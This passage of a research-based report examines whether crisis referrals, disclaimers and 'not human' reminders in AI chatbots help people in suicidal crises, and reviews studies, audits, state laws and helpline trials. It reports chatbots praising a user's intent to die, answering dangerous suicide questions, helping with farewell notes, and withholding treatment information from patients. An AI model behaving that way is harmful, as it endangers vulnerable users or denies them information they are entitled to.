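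Tsypes and colleagues gave 240 rounds of this task to two samples, both of which included healthy people for comparison. One was 171 adults aged 18 to 45, most of whom had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and recurrent suicidal thoughts. The other was 143 adults aged 50 to 80, most of whom had depression. In both samples, people whose suicide attempts had been medically serious explored too little. They were less likely than others to try a different time after a choice that won nothing. In the younger sample, people whose attempts had been less serious explored more than healthy people did, so suicidal people do not all decide badly in the same way. The older sample included only 13 people with medically serious attempts.

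Narrow exploration is partly an argument for crisis referrals, because someone who can't think of alternatives could benefit from a message that names one. But naming an option doesn't guarantee that people will try it. The players in this task could see the whole circle throughout, and some still stayed close to a choice that wasn't working.

### Ten minutes or ten years

A crisis referral also needs time to work. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 48% said they made the attempt within 10 minutes of their first thought of suicide in that episode, and 74% said they made it within 10 minutes of deciding to. When asked what they had been thinking about in the interval, only one of the patients mentioned ways of solving the problem.

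Other studies have found similarly short times. The Harvard School of Public Health's *When?* cites a 2001 study of people who nearly died in a suicide attempt, 71% of whom said they had decided within the previous hour. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* that the process took a median of 30 minutes from start to finish, though it took more than two hours for a quarter of the people. There may be two patterns. ScienceAlert reported a study in which most people had thought about suicide either for less than five minutes or for more than three hours.

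In the largest series, from northern Japan, Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues grouped 2,274 emergency patients by how long before their suicide attempt the suicidal thoughts had begun (*The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, 2015).

| | Same day | 2–7 days before | More than 7 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,358 (59.7%) | 492 (21.6%) | 424 (18.6%) |
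| Average age | 34.7 | 38.4 | 41.4 |
| Had consulted nobody beforehand | 69.4% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| In outpatient psychiatric treatment | 66.8% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| Earlier attempt in the past year | 45.0% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| Died | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

People in the same-day group had only hours to consult anyone, and they were the least likely to have done so. The thoughts that led to this attempt began that day, but the group was already at risk. Two thirds were already in psychiatric treatment, and almost half had made another attempt within the past year.

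Figures like these probably exaggerate how sudden suicide is. Otsuka and colleagues left out another 544 patients because they couldn't establish when the suicidal thoughts had begun. Of these, 52 died, compared with 36 in the three included groups combined. The other studies mostly rely on people who survived and could be interviewed. In Innsbruck, patients who had taken longer than 10 minutes reported a stronger intention to die, so people who die may on average have thought about it for longer.

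Longer interviews suggest a much slower process. For *The forever decision* (2024), Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands who had attempted suicide in the past year. Their suicidal thoughts had begun at a median age of 15, and most had started planning years before the attempt. Twenty-five of the 27 were receiving psychological care at the time. When asked what could have prevented the attempt, most said they had not felt taken seriously enough.

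Both findings can be true, because a person can live with suicidal thoughts for years and still make the final decision in minutes. For *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had recently attempted suicide. Thirteen described being torn between living and dying beforehand, and twelve said the decision itself was sudden. One woman said her doubts were "not resolved, just … silenced". Five described feeling numb or detached, and seven were still torn during the attempt. The researchers were looking for the phases of a model that some of them had helped to develop, which may have made the accounts look more alike than they were.

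If that model is right, a small interruption, such as a ringing phone, can bring the doubts back, which is encouraging for people designing safeguards. A message on a screen might do the same, though a phone call has the advantage of connecting the person with someone else.

Some people may have no warning period. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reports that 11% to 17% of people in studies say they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt. They would have had no such thoughts to tell a chatbot about, so a referral triggered by a mention of suicide would not have appeared.

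### Pulling away from help

Even with enough time, people may not want the help that a referral offers. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, asked 302 Australian university students about their suicidal thoughts and where they would go for help. Students with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to turn to friends, family or mental health professionals, and more inclined to turn to no one. This pattern, called help-negation, appeared even in students whose thoughts were too mild to count as a clinical problem. Depressive symptoms strengthened the effect on students' intentions to turn to friends, family or no one.

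If help-negation applies to crisis lines, a referral is least attractive to the people who need it most. In *Cognitive, affective and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts*, Wilson, Svenson and Caputi (2013) compared 279 people who had suicidal thoughts with 279 similar people who didn't, none of whom were seeking help. Their results pointed to how people manage their emotions and how much support they think they have, rather than distorted thinking, as the main causes. If they are right, it may not be enough for a company to write a better message that corrects false beliefs, such as the belief that counsellors will be judgemental. They also warn that campaigns aimed at stigma and mistaken beliefs could do harm if they imply that these are the main reason people don't seek help.

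That was a conference presentation, so it shouldn't settle the question. Some explanations also overlap. "Nobody would help me" is a belief about support, and for some people it is accurate. But if Wilson and colleagues are right, adding reassuring facts to a referral would help little, because the user would still have to contact a stranger while feeling unsupported.

A more basic limitation is that the student survey measured suicidal thoughts and intentions to seek help at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Suicidal thoughts may put people off seeking help, but people who don't seek help may also become more suicidal, and loneliness could cause both.

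People in a suicidal crisis have more contact with others than their stated intentions suggest. In Innsbruck, 80 of the 82 patients said they could have contacted someone before the attempt, and 63 did have contact with somebody, mostly by phone with a partner, relative or friend. But only 16 of those 63 told that person they wanted to die, and another 25 felt they had hinted at it. Like Rottenberg, who kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, many were in touch with people who could have helped but told them little. Teismann and colleagues estimate that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't disclose them to others, which leaves a sizeable minority who do.

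### Psychosis, mania, intoxication and adolescence

Psychosis impairs the ability to act on a warning mainly by distorting beliefs. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that people with psychosis tend to form overconfident beliefs from very little evidence, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania in their own UK clinics. A user who believes that the chatbot has a special message for them may decide that a disclaimer applies only to other people.

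Mania probably affects motivation most. Appelbaum reports that people with active symptoms of bipolar disorder may be as impaired as people with schizophrenia, and that failure to recognise that they are ill is the best predictor of incapacity in psychiatric patients. A user who feels better than ever has little reason to stop what they are doing and call for help, even if they understand the warning.

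Intoxication weakens attention first, then every later stage. It's also temporary, which is why WikEM's *Capacity Assessment* tells emergency doctors to check for it as a reversible cause of incapacity. A message that fails at midnight might therefore work the next morning if it is still on the screen. Intoxication also seems to be associated with haste. In the Indian study, people who took more than two hours were less often intoxicated than the rest.

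For adolescents, the main difficulty may be the last stage, behaviour, because events can move so fast. In US data cited by the Harvard School of Public Health, a third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a break-up, within the previous 24 hours. A teenager might have only that evening to read a referral and find somewhere private to call. The other two thirds had no known crisis in the previous day, so this pattern doesn't apply to every young person at risk.

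### A lasting trait or a passing state

Almost none of this research observed anyone during a crisis. Zerekidze and colleagues tested people an average of one month after the attempt, and say it remains unclear whether the differences are temporary or lasting. If they are lasting, they were also present on ordinary days, so they are little help in measuring what a crisis adds. If they are temporary, they had probably faded by the time of the test, so people in a crisis would be more impaired than the results suggest.

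*A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, written for doctors, leans towards treating the impairment as temporary. It describes suicide attempts as often impulsive and brief, and says that patients may be able to make sound decisions about their health once the impulse has passed. The closest to a test over time is a study by Tsypes and colleagues, which asked 84 people with borderline personality disorder about suicidal thoughts six times a day for 21 days. Those who adjusted less to wins and losses in the dot task had such thoughts more often. This links laboratory behaviour to suicidal thoughts in daily life, though not to attempts, and suggests a tendency that lasts at least for weeks. The impairment could easily be both lasting and temporary, with an underlying weakness that gets worse under stress.

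Some people in a suicidal crisis can still act on warnings. Many psychiatric patients with serious illnesses pass tests of decision-making capacity, many people with suicidal thoughts tell someone, and some call a crisis line. Treating everyone in crisis as incapable would give others a reason to override their choices. According to Teismann and colleagues, the line between impaired and intact autonomy is hard to draw for any one person, because hopelessness, tunnel vision and extreme psychological pain often accompany serious suicidality and may affect the person's capacity.

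The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a crisis can impair some of the abilities a warning depends on, to a degree that differs between people and probably from hour to hour. The impairment is likely to matter most when people decide fastest, though the evidence for this is mixed. The 20 people with the shortest planning times in the 2026 study showed the most relevant differences, but in Japan the same-day group was functioning better overall than the others. Even a person with all four abilities intact needs time to use them, and nearly half of the patients in Innsbruck would have had at most 10 minutes to notice a message, believe it, dial the number and start talking.

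## Disclaimers and "not human" reminders in AI products

Few of the disclaimers and reminders in AI products are about emergencies. A user sees the same warning under the chat box that the AI can make mistakes, whether they are planning a holiday or thinking about suicide. These messages fall into four main kinds, each meant to correct a different error.

| Message | Example | Error it tries to correct |
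|---|---|---|
| Accuracy notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Assuming that an answer is true |
| Competence disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor" | Treating an answer as a professional's judgement |
| Advice to see a professional | "Talk to a doctor or therapist about this" | Using the chatbot in place of care |
| "Not human" reminder | "You are not talking to a human" | Taking the chatbot for a person |

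An accuracy notice helps someone who was about to trust a wrong answer and is able to check it. A user can look up a train time, but someone who asks a chatbot whether their life will ever get better has no way to check the answer. Researchers writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to stop people from treating a chatbot like a person, and they think even a cleverer intervention may fail because the tendency is so deep. The experiment with labels on flattering chatbots, described earlier, supports their doubt.

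Some users also have mistaken beliefs about accountability and privacy that none of the four messages corrects. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants took the chatbot's human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability. They also wrongly believed that what they told it was protected by the privacy rules that bind a licensed therapist. Someone can know that ChatGPT is a machine and still believe this. The sample was small and recruited online, so the study can't show how common these beliefs are, but it suggests that "not human" is a poor summary of what users need to know.

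### How often models give them

*Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit that found professional advice in 85% of responses and competence disclaimers in 11%, also shows when models use these messages. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, on conditions such as depression, insomnia and bulimia, each in three voices: a clinician's clipped notes, a relative's plain prose and a patient's hurried typing. They paired every version with each of five questions about treatment and gave each combination to all 41 models three times, for a total of 855 responses per model (19 × 3 × 5 × 3).

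*Curbside Chatbots* found that models recommended a professional in 95% of responses when the user appeared to be a patient or caregiver, and in 66% when the user appeared to be a clinician. They disclaimed medical competence in 14% and 6% of responses, respectively. Questions about medication drew the most disclaimers, at 21%. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the wording of the cases, because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis and the patient's version usually just described symptoms.

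The advice to see a professional is so common that it tells users little about their own situation. All three GPT-5.6 models tested gave it to patients 100% of the time, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Two of the 19 cases, ordinary stress and grief three weeks after the death of a spouse, were controls in which treatment was probably unnecessary. A user with ordinary stress therefore gets the same advice as one with a first episode of schizophrenia.

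Models also protect patients by giving them less information. When asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, they recommended the only drug approved for it in the US in 92% of responses to clinicians but only 18% of responses to patients. Responses to patients or caregivers that did include the drug usually mentioned a prescriber too. Giving less information is closer to a behavioural safeguard than a disclaimer is, but a patient may never hear of a treatment that could help.

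Competence disclaimers depend much more on the model. Twenty-one of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2% of their responses, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The table shows how often older and newer models from several developers disclaimed competence to patients.

| Developer and model line | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Flash | 31% (2.5) | 1% (3.7) |
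| Moonshot, Kimi | 27% (K2.6) | 1% (K3) |
| Alibaba, Qwen Plus | 91% (3.5) | 51% (3.7) |
| xAI, Grok | 56% (4.3) | 40% (4.6) |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet | 2% (4.5) | 3% (5) |

*Curbside Chatbots* reports no clear pattern across developers or generations in how often models give medical disclaimers. Disclaimers have become rarer in some model lines, but Anthropic's and Mistral's models have hardly ever used them, and two smaller, older Qwen models used far fewer than Qwen 3.5 Plus.

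Comparing rates from different studies is even riskier, because the rates depend on who counts and how. The audit used a language model to code the responses, and the researchers checked its results against those of human coders. The humans found advice to see a professional in 74% of responses, while the model found it in 85%. Even the human coders agreed with one another on only 77% of responses. Two studies could therefore report rates 11 percentage points apart even if the chatbots' responses were the same. The "not a doctor" count is more reliable, since human coders agreed on 93% of responses.

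The audit also tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, with a single question and no follow-up. Consumer apps add their own instructions, safety features and notices, so a ChatGPT user may see more disclaimers than these figures suggest, or different ones. The cases were requests for treatment advice, so the rates don't measure how a model responds when someone is in danger.

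### What New York and California require

Companies choose how often to show most of these messages, but US states have started to regulate the "not human" reminder. The laws apply to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user.

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken or written, so the law seems to allow a written notice even when the user is talking to the product and may not be looking at the screen.

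A separate section, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses them, and must then refer the user to a crisis service such as 988.

California's governor signed a similar law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires less disclosure to adults, since an operator has to tell them that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are interacting with AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required reminders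 every three hours for all users.

California also requires operators to have a crisis protocol and publish it. From July 2027 they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This figure will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that a product has many users at risk, detects risk well or often raises false alarms. The count also doesn't measure how many people contacted the service they were referred to.

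In New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the state's AI companion law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's law lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

It's unclear whether either law covers a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. New York's definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Because the definition depends on what the product was designed to do, a company could argue that its assistant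 falls outside it even when a user has turned the assistant into a therapist called Harry. California's broader definition covers a chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, whatever its maker intended.

Even where the reminders apply, a notice every three hours would usually come too late in crises as short as many of those in the Innsbruck study, and it would only tell the user that the chatbot isn't human. Only the crisis protocols in these laws respond to danger, and they mostly require another message.

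### What later laws added

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington and Oregon passed two of the more detailed laws in March 2026. The table compares these two laws with the two original ones.

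| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not human" notice for adults | At the start and every 3 hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start and every 3 hours | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human |
| Reminders for minors | Same as for adults | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Every 3 hours |
| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, then further intervention if the thoughts continue |
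| Public count of referrals | No | Yes, through the state | Yes | Yes |

In a six-and-a-half-hour conversation, an adult in Washington would see three notices and a minor would see seven. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows several other combinations of age and interval across the states. The text of these four laws gives no reason for choosing three hours, or one hour for a child. The more often reminders appear, the more users are likely to habituate to them.

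The statutes are less uniform than summaries suggest. In California and Oregon, a company whose product is plainly a chatbot may not have to tell adults that they are talking to AI, although Tobey and colleagues write that all 12 laws require this notice. Hawaii and California both require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Because of this requirement, Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, but they leave out California's.

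The more important additions restrict what the chatbot itself may do. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the notice. Without such measures, a one-line reminder can be outweighed by hours of conversation in which the chatbot may act like a person. For minors, the law also restricts techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as acting hurt when the user wants to leave or encouraging the user to keep secrets from their parents.

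The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further on crises than the New York and California laws by addressing cases where the first referral doesn't work. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after getting a referral, the operator's protocol must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices and expertise. The law doesn't specify what this should be, so another message might satisfy it.

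Several states prohibit operators from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado extends this ban to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Such a ban should work better than a "not a doctor" disclaimer, because a user who never hears the false claim doesn't need a correction. It won't help much when users ask the chatbot to play a therapist and know that the role is fictional.

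*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Oregon and Washington laws as a "next generation" that extends regulation to engagement and design. New York followed in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen features in companion chatbots for users under 18 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or that it has an actual relationship with the child, and it may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it may be hard to distinguish ordinary friendly conversation from prohibited behaviour.

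A notice every three hours, however, is easy to define and check, which probably helps explain why lawmakers started with it.

### The argument over reminders

Washington lawmakers argue in their law's findings that companion chatbots can sustain long, personalised conversations that influence what users believe, feel and do, and that they can imitate empathy and intimacy in ways that video games and social media can't. For minors, this may blur the difference between a person and a machine, which could lead to emotional dependency or reinforce thoughts of self-harm. Ongoing disclosure is supposed to keep the difference clear.

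New York's lawmakers were also concerned about adults. The New York State Senate describes companion chatbot users as often vulnerable, "of all ages", and looking for someone to talk to. WSKG (2025) reported that the lawmaker Alex Bores compared the crisis protocol to the rules that require some professionals to report a person at risk. The law requires less than this comparison suggests, because those professionals must tell someone else, while the chatbot only has to tell the user.

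Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, think recurring reminders could do harm. They argued this in an opinion paper in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They drew on other studies and did not test any reminders themselves.

They start from the premise that attached users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius told the journalist Kokal (2026) about an earlier study the two did of people who used Replika, an app advertised as an AI companion. The users formed long-term friendships and romances with the chatbot while aware that it was an AI. If they didn't become attached because they mistook the chatbot for a person, reminding them that it is an AI is unlikely to end the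 attachment.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders could strengthen users' attachment to a chatbot. It says that people often confide in chatbots precisely because they aren't human and so won't judge or gossip, and that confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener. A reminder that no human is listening could therefore encourage users to confide more. Rottenberg's case shows that this kind of disclosure happens, but not that a notice would have increased it.

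The other risk is distress. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human, and a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. At the extreme, the researchers worry that someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo says that one young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), she also mentions two teenagers who had written about "shifting" to another reality, but says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other difficulties caused both.

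The claim that attached users know the chatbot isn't human has direct support, but the claim about disclosure needs an extra step. Because these users learn nothing new from a reminder, it can affect them only by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment. That could make them confide more, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, or pause and call a friend, as lawmakers hope. Only an experiment could show which happens more often.

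The evidence for distress is also indirect. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. A companion's sudden change in behavior is very different from a small notice that appears at regular intervals. These accounts seem more relevant to whether the chatbot should deliver the reminder itself. A notice from the company, visibly separate from the conversation, might be less upsetting than the same words from a companion that was affectionate a moment ago, but it might also be easier to ignore.

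Laestadius points out that a person can know something isn't human and still feel that it's "a bit sentient". *Beyond humanism* similarly describes people who know they are conversing with a computer but feel they are talking to "someone". It also quotes Replika's maker, which markets the product as "The AI companion who cares". If these users are mistaken, it is about whether the chatbot has feelings, and "you are not talking to a human" doesn't address that.

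Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York's law makes companies say the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section does not contain those words. They may come from a different bill, summarised by BillTrack50, which would have required a statement in bold capitals that the companion is a computer program without human emotions. That message would address the belief that a chatbot cares more directly, but if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, it would also be more painful to read.

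### Which users a reminder could help

A reminder is most useful to someone who is confused about what they are talking to. This could be a young child, or an adult whose chatbot has told them it is a person. It may also be someone with a mental illness. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with some mental illnesses may not understand a chatbot's limits compared with a human's, including that it can't provide care in a crisis. For them, "this is a computer program and it cannot send help" would be more useful than "not human", because it tells them what the chatbot can't do.

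Psychosis is a harder case because a person who is convinced that a chatbot is conscious may explain away a reminder that it isn't human. An early, plain correction might help someone who is only starting to suspect that the chatbot is conscious. Reminders are therefore probably most useful before the belief is firm, although nobody has shown this for companion chatbots.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie to a user about whether it is human, and that companies should not be able to market one ambiguously. She disagrees with lawmakers, and with an American Psychological Association panel that encourages developers to build in notifications, about repeatedly reminding people who already know. A clear notice at the start, an honest answer whenever the user asks and a ban on claiming to be human would satisfy most of what both sides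 want. California's rule for adults is close to the first, and Washington's law requires all three.

Timing may matter more than frequency. UW-Milwaukee reports that the researchers expect reminders to be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and Laestadius wants to know when companies should pause them. The laws allow some flexibility, because "at least every three hours" sets only a maximum gap. A company could show the notice after two hours, during a casual conversation, so that it isn't due an hour later when the user is talking about suicide. To do this, the company would need a way to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

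Chatbot companies are also in the best position to test reminders. Laestadius notes that researchers can't easily reproduce an emotional crisis in a laboratory, or get ethical approval to study one, whereas the companies already have the data. She would like the companies to share it with independent researchers and to commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

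## Crisis hotline messages and who follows them

A crisis referral protects a user only if six things happen: the product shows the message, the number is right for the user's country, and the user opens or dials it, makes contact, gets an answer and is helped. Researchers have studied all six steps, but in different people, countries and years, so you can't multiply their results to calculate how many users a referral protects.

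Most tests of chatbots stop after the first two steps. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) criticize many studies for treating the display of a hotline number as proof of a good response, even though the user still has to do everything else. They work for Crisis Text Line, a US text-message counselling service, so they have a stake in whether people use such services.

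### Whether the right number appears

In 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski published a test of 29 chatbots. Of these, 24 were mental health products and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers wrote a series of increasingly serious messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common tool for assessing suicide risk. The first said that the user felt very depressed, and the last expressed an immediate intention to die. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, they looked for a consistent and responsible reaction, the correct emergency number, advice to contact a specialist and a clear statement of the chatbot's limits.

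According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), none of the 29 chatbots tested gave an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 as marginal, meaning that the response fell short but probably didn't increase the risk, and 14 as inadequate. One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" by praising the user's determination. Twenty-three suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country, so at most five suggested emergency care and gave a suitable number straight away.

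Most of the wrong numbers were American, so a user in Poland could follow the message's instructions and reach nobody. Pichowicz told Science in Poland (*Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*) that even after the testers entered a country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the correct local number.

The adequacy rating is harder to interpret than the wrong numbers. Pichowicz thinks a chatbot should say plainly that it cannot help and tell the user to seek professional help immediately. A chatbot could therefore lose marks for leaving out a disclaimer, and it isn't clear that a person in crisis benefits from reading one.

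The largest companies' chatbots seem to give crisis resources that match the user's location. In December 2025, a journalist in London who was testing several chatbots for The Verge told them about having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT and Gemini quickly gave accurate British resources, and the numbers changed to match when the journalist used software to appear to be in another country. Replika, a companion app, ignored the disclosure and chatted about its own name. It gave British resources only after the journalist repeated the request.

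Larger tests also show that referrals are less reliable outside the main products. In an October 2025 study of simulated conversations with teenagers, general-purpose models failed to refer the user to suitable help in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. In June 2026, *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* rated the crisis features of AI mental health apps. The apps averaged 24.9 points out of 65, and the best, Wysa, scored 40.3.

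Part of the reason may be how small companies build their apps. Many of them send users' messages to a large developer's model through a programming interface, which lacks some of the protections on the developer's own website. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each by both routes. For the questions clinicians rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 4.6% of the time on the consumer websites and 24.8% of the time through the programming interface. Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers, not referrals, and a reply can contain both. In one of their examples, the model answers a question about suicide methods and then gives the 988 number, so a referral doesn't make the rest of a reply safe.

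Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that leading models are now far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. But most are still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should be apparent. In such a conversation, the model is unlikely to refer the user to a hotline because it treats the message as a writing task.

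Referrals can also appear too often. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots showed crisis resources in some lower-risk scenarios and missed more obvious high-risk ones. This is probably the worst combination, because users learn to see the message as irrelevant before they need it.

### The Dutch trial

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people have already found a helpline's website, so they are probably more open to calling than someone who mentions suicide to a chatbot.

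Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested whether a more personal message would persuade more people to contact the helpline. In autumn 2022 they invited people taking the self-test to join a trial, excluding anyone under 16, anyone who scored below the severe range and anyone already very likely to contact the helpline. They randomly assigned the remaining 1,222 people to one of two groups.

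The website first asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counsellor, offering five reasons, such as "I'm scared to talk about my feelings", and an option for other reasons. It then showed 612 people the helpline's standard advice. The other 610 saw a message about the reason they had chosen, with friendly advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help, two quotations from counsellors and a note that 113 receives about 450 requests for help a day. Both groups could then click one of two buttons, "exit" or "helpline".

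Among people who finished, 33.1% of those who got a tailored message (122 of 369) pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of those who got the standard text (144 of 403). The difference could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18), so at best tailoring might have raised the share from about 36% to about 40%. The results were similar for men and for people aged 40 to 70, the two groups the researchers most wanted to reach.

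The tailored message made people say they were more likely to contact the helpline. On a five-point scale, their average rating rose from 2.41 to 2.78, compared with a rise from 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers couldn't find out whether any of the participants called later.

The most common reason for not wanting to talk, chosen by 27% of those who finished, was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". Yet the average score on the self-test was about 33 out of 50, well above the cut-off of 21 for severe suicidal thoughts. These people could immediately dismiss a referral that begins "If you are in crisis" because they don't think it describes them.

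In this trial, a higher score for suicidal thoughts made no detectable difference to how much people pressed "helpline", although help-negation predicts that those with the worst thoughts would press it least. This result is mildly encouraging, but everyone in the trial had severe thoughts, and a pattern that runs from mild to severe would be hard to see in such a narrow range.

### The Koko trial

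The other large trial of this approach had a more positive result. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied Koko, an app where anonymous users help one another with distressing thoughts. In a separate survey, Koko's users were 18 on average.

The trial registry lists 39,450 participants, but the result comes from far fewer. Koko assigned people to a group when they created an account, so the registry figure includes everyone who signed up during six weeks in 2017. Of these, 29,304 posted something, and software and human moderators together flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. Only 652 of those flagged (41.3%) answered the follow-up questions.

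Everyone Koko flagged saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 people in the control group got only this list. Koko asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services. Of those who later answered the follow-up, only 21.8% had said "very likely". Anyone who gave a different answer saw a menu of common reasons for not using crisis services. People most often chose "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and "Thoughts too intense" (30.7%). Tapping a reason brought up a short reply. For example, someone worried about the police could read that hotlines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

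Five hours later, Koko sent everyone a notification asking whether they had tried any of the services. In the group that got the extra questions and replies, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one additional person for every 11 who received the intervention. If everyone who didn't answer had tried nothing, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional person for every 23.

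Because many people didn't answer, the true share of the control group who had tried a service could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the people who didn't answer had tried one, to 76%, if all of them had. Similar proportions of both groups answered, which makes it less likely that the missing answers created the difference between the groups. But people at high risk made up slightly more of those who didn't answer (50.6%) than of those who did (45.8%), so the trial is less informative about them.

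The answers may also be unreliable. About a third of the people Koko flagged said they weren't in crisis or had posted about someone else, but more than 40% of them still reported using a crisis service when Koko followed up. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them had denied a real crisis. It could equally mean that some people counted opening a web page as "trying" a service, or said yes because they thought they should.

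About 5% of those who answered said they had used a suicide hotline, while about 16% said they had used Crisis Text Line. Many others didn't say which service they tried. The difference makes sense for young people who were already typing, especially as some said they had no phone. A chatbot that offers only a number to call may be directing users to the form of contact they like least.

Morris co-founded Koko, and Koko's users had agreed to research only by accepting its terms and conditions, which raises ethical questions of its own.

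### An alternative to the hotline number

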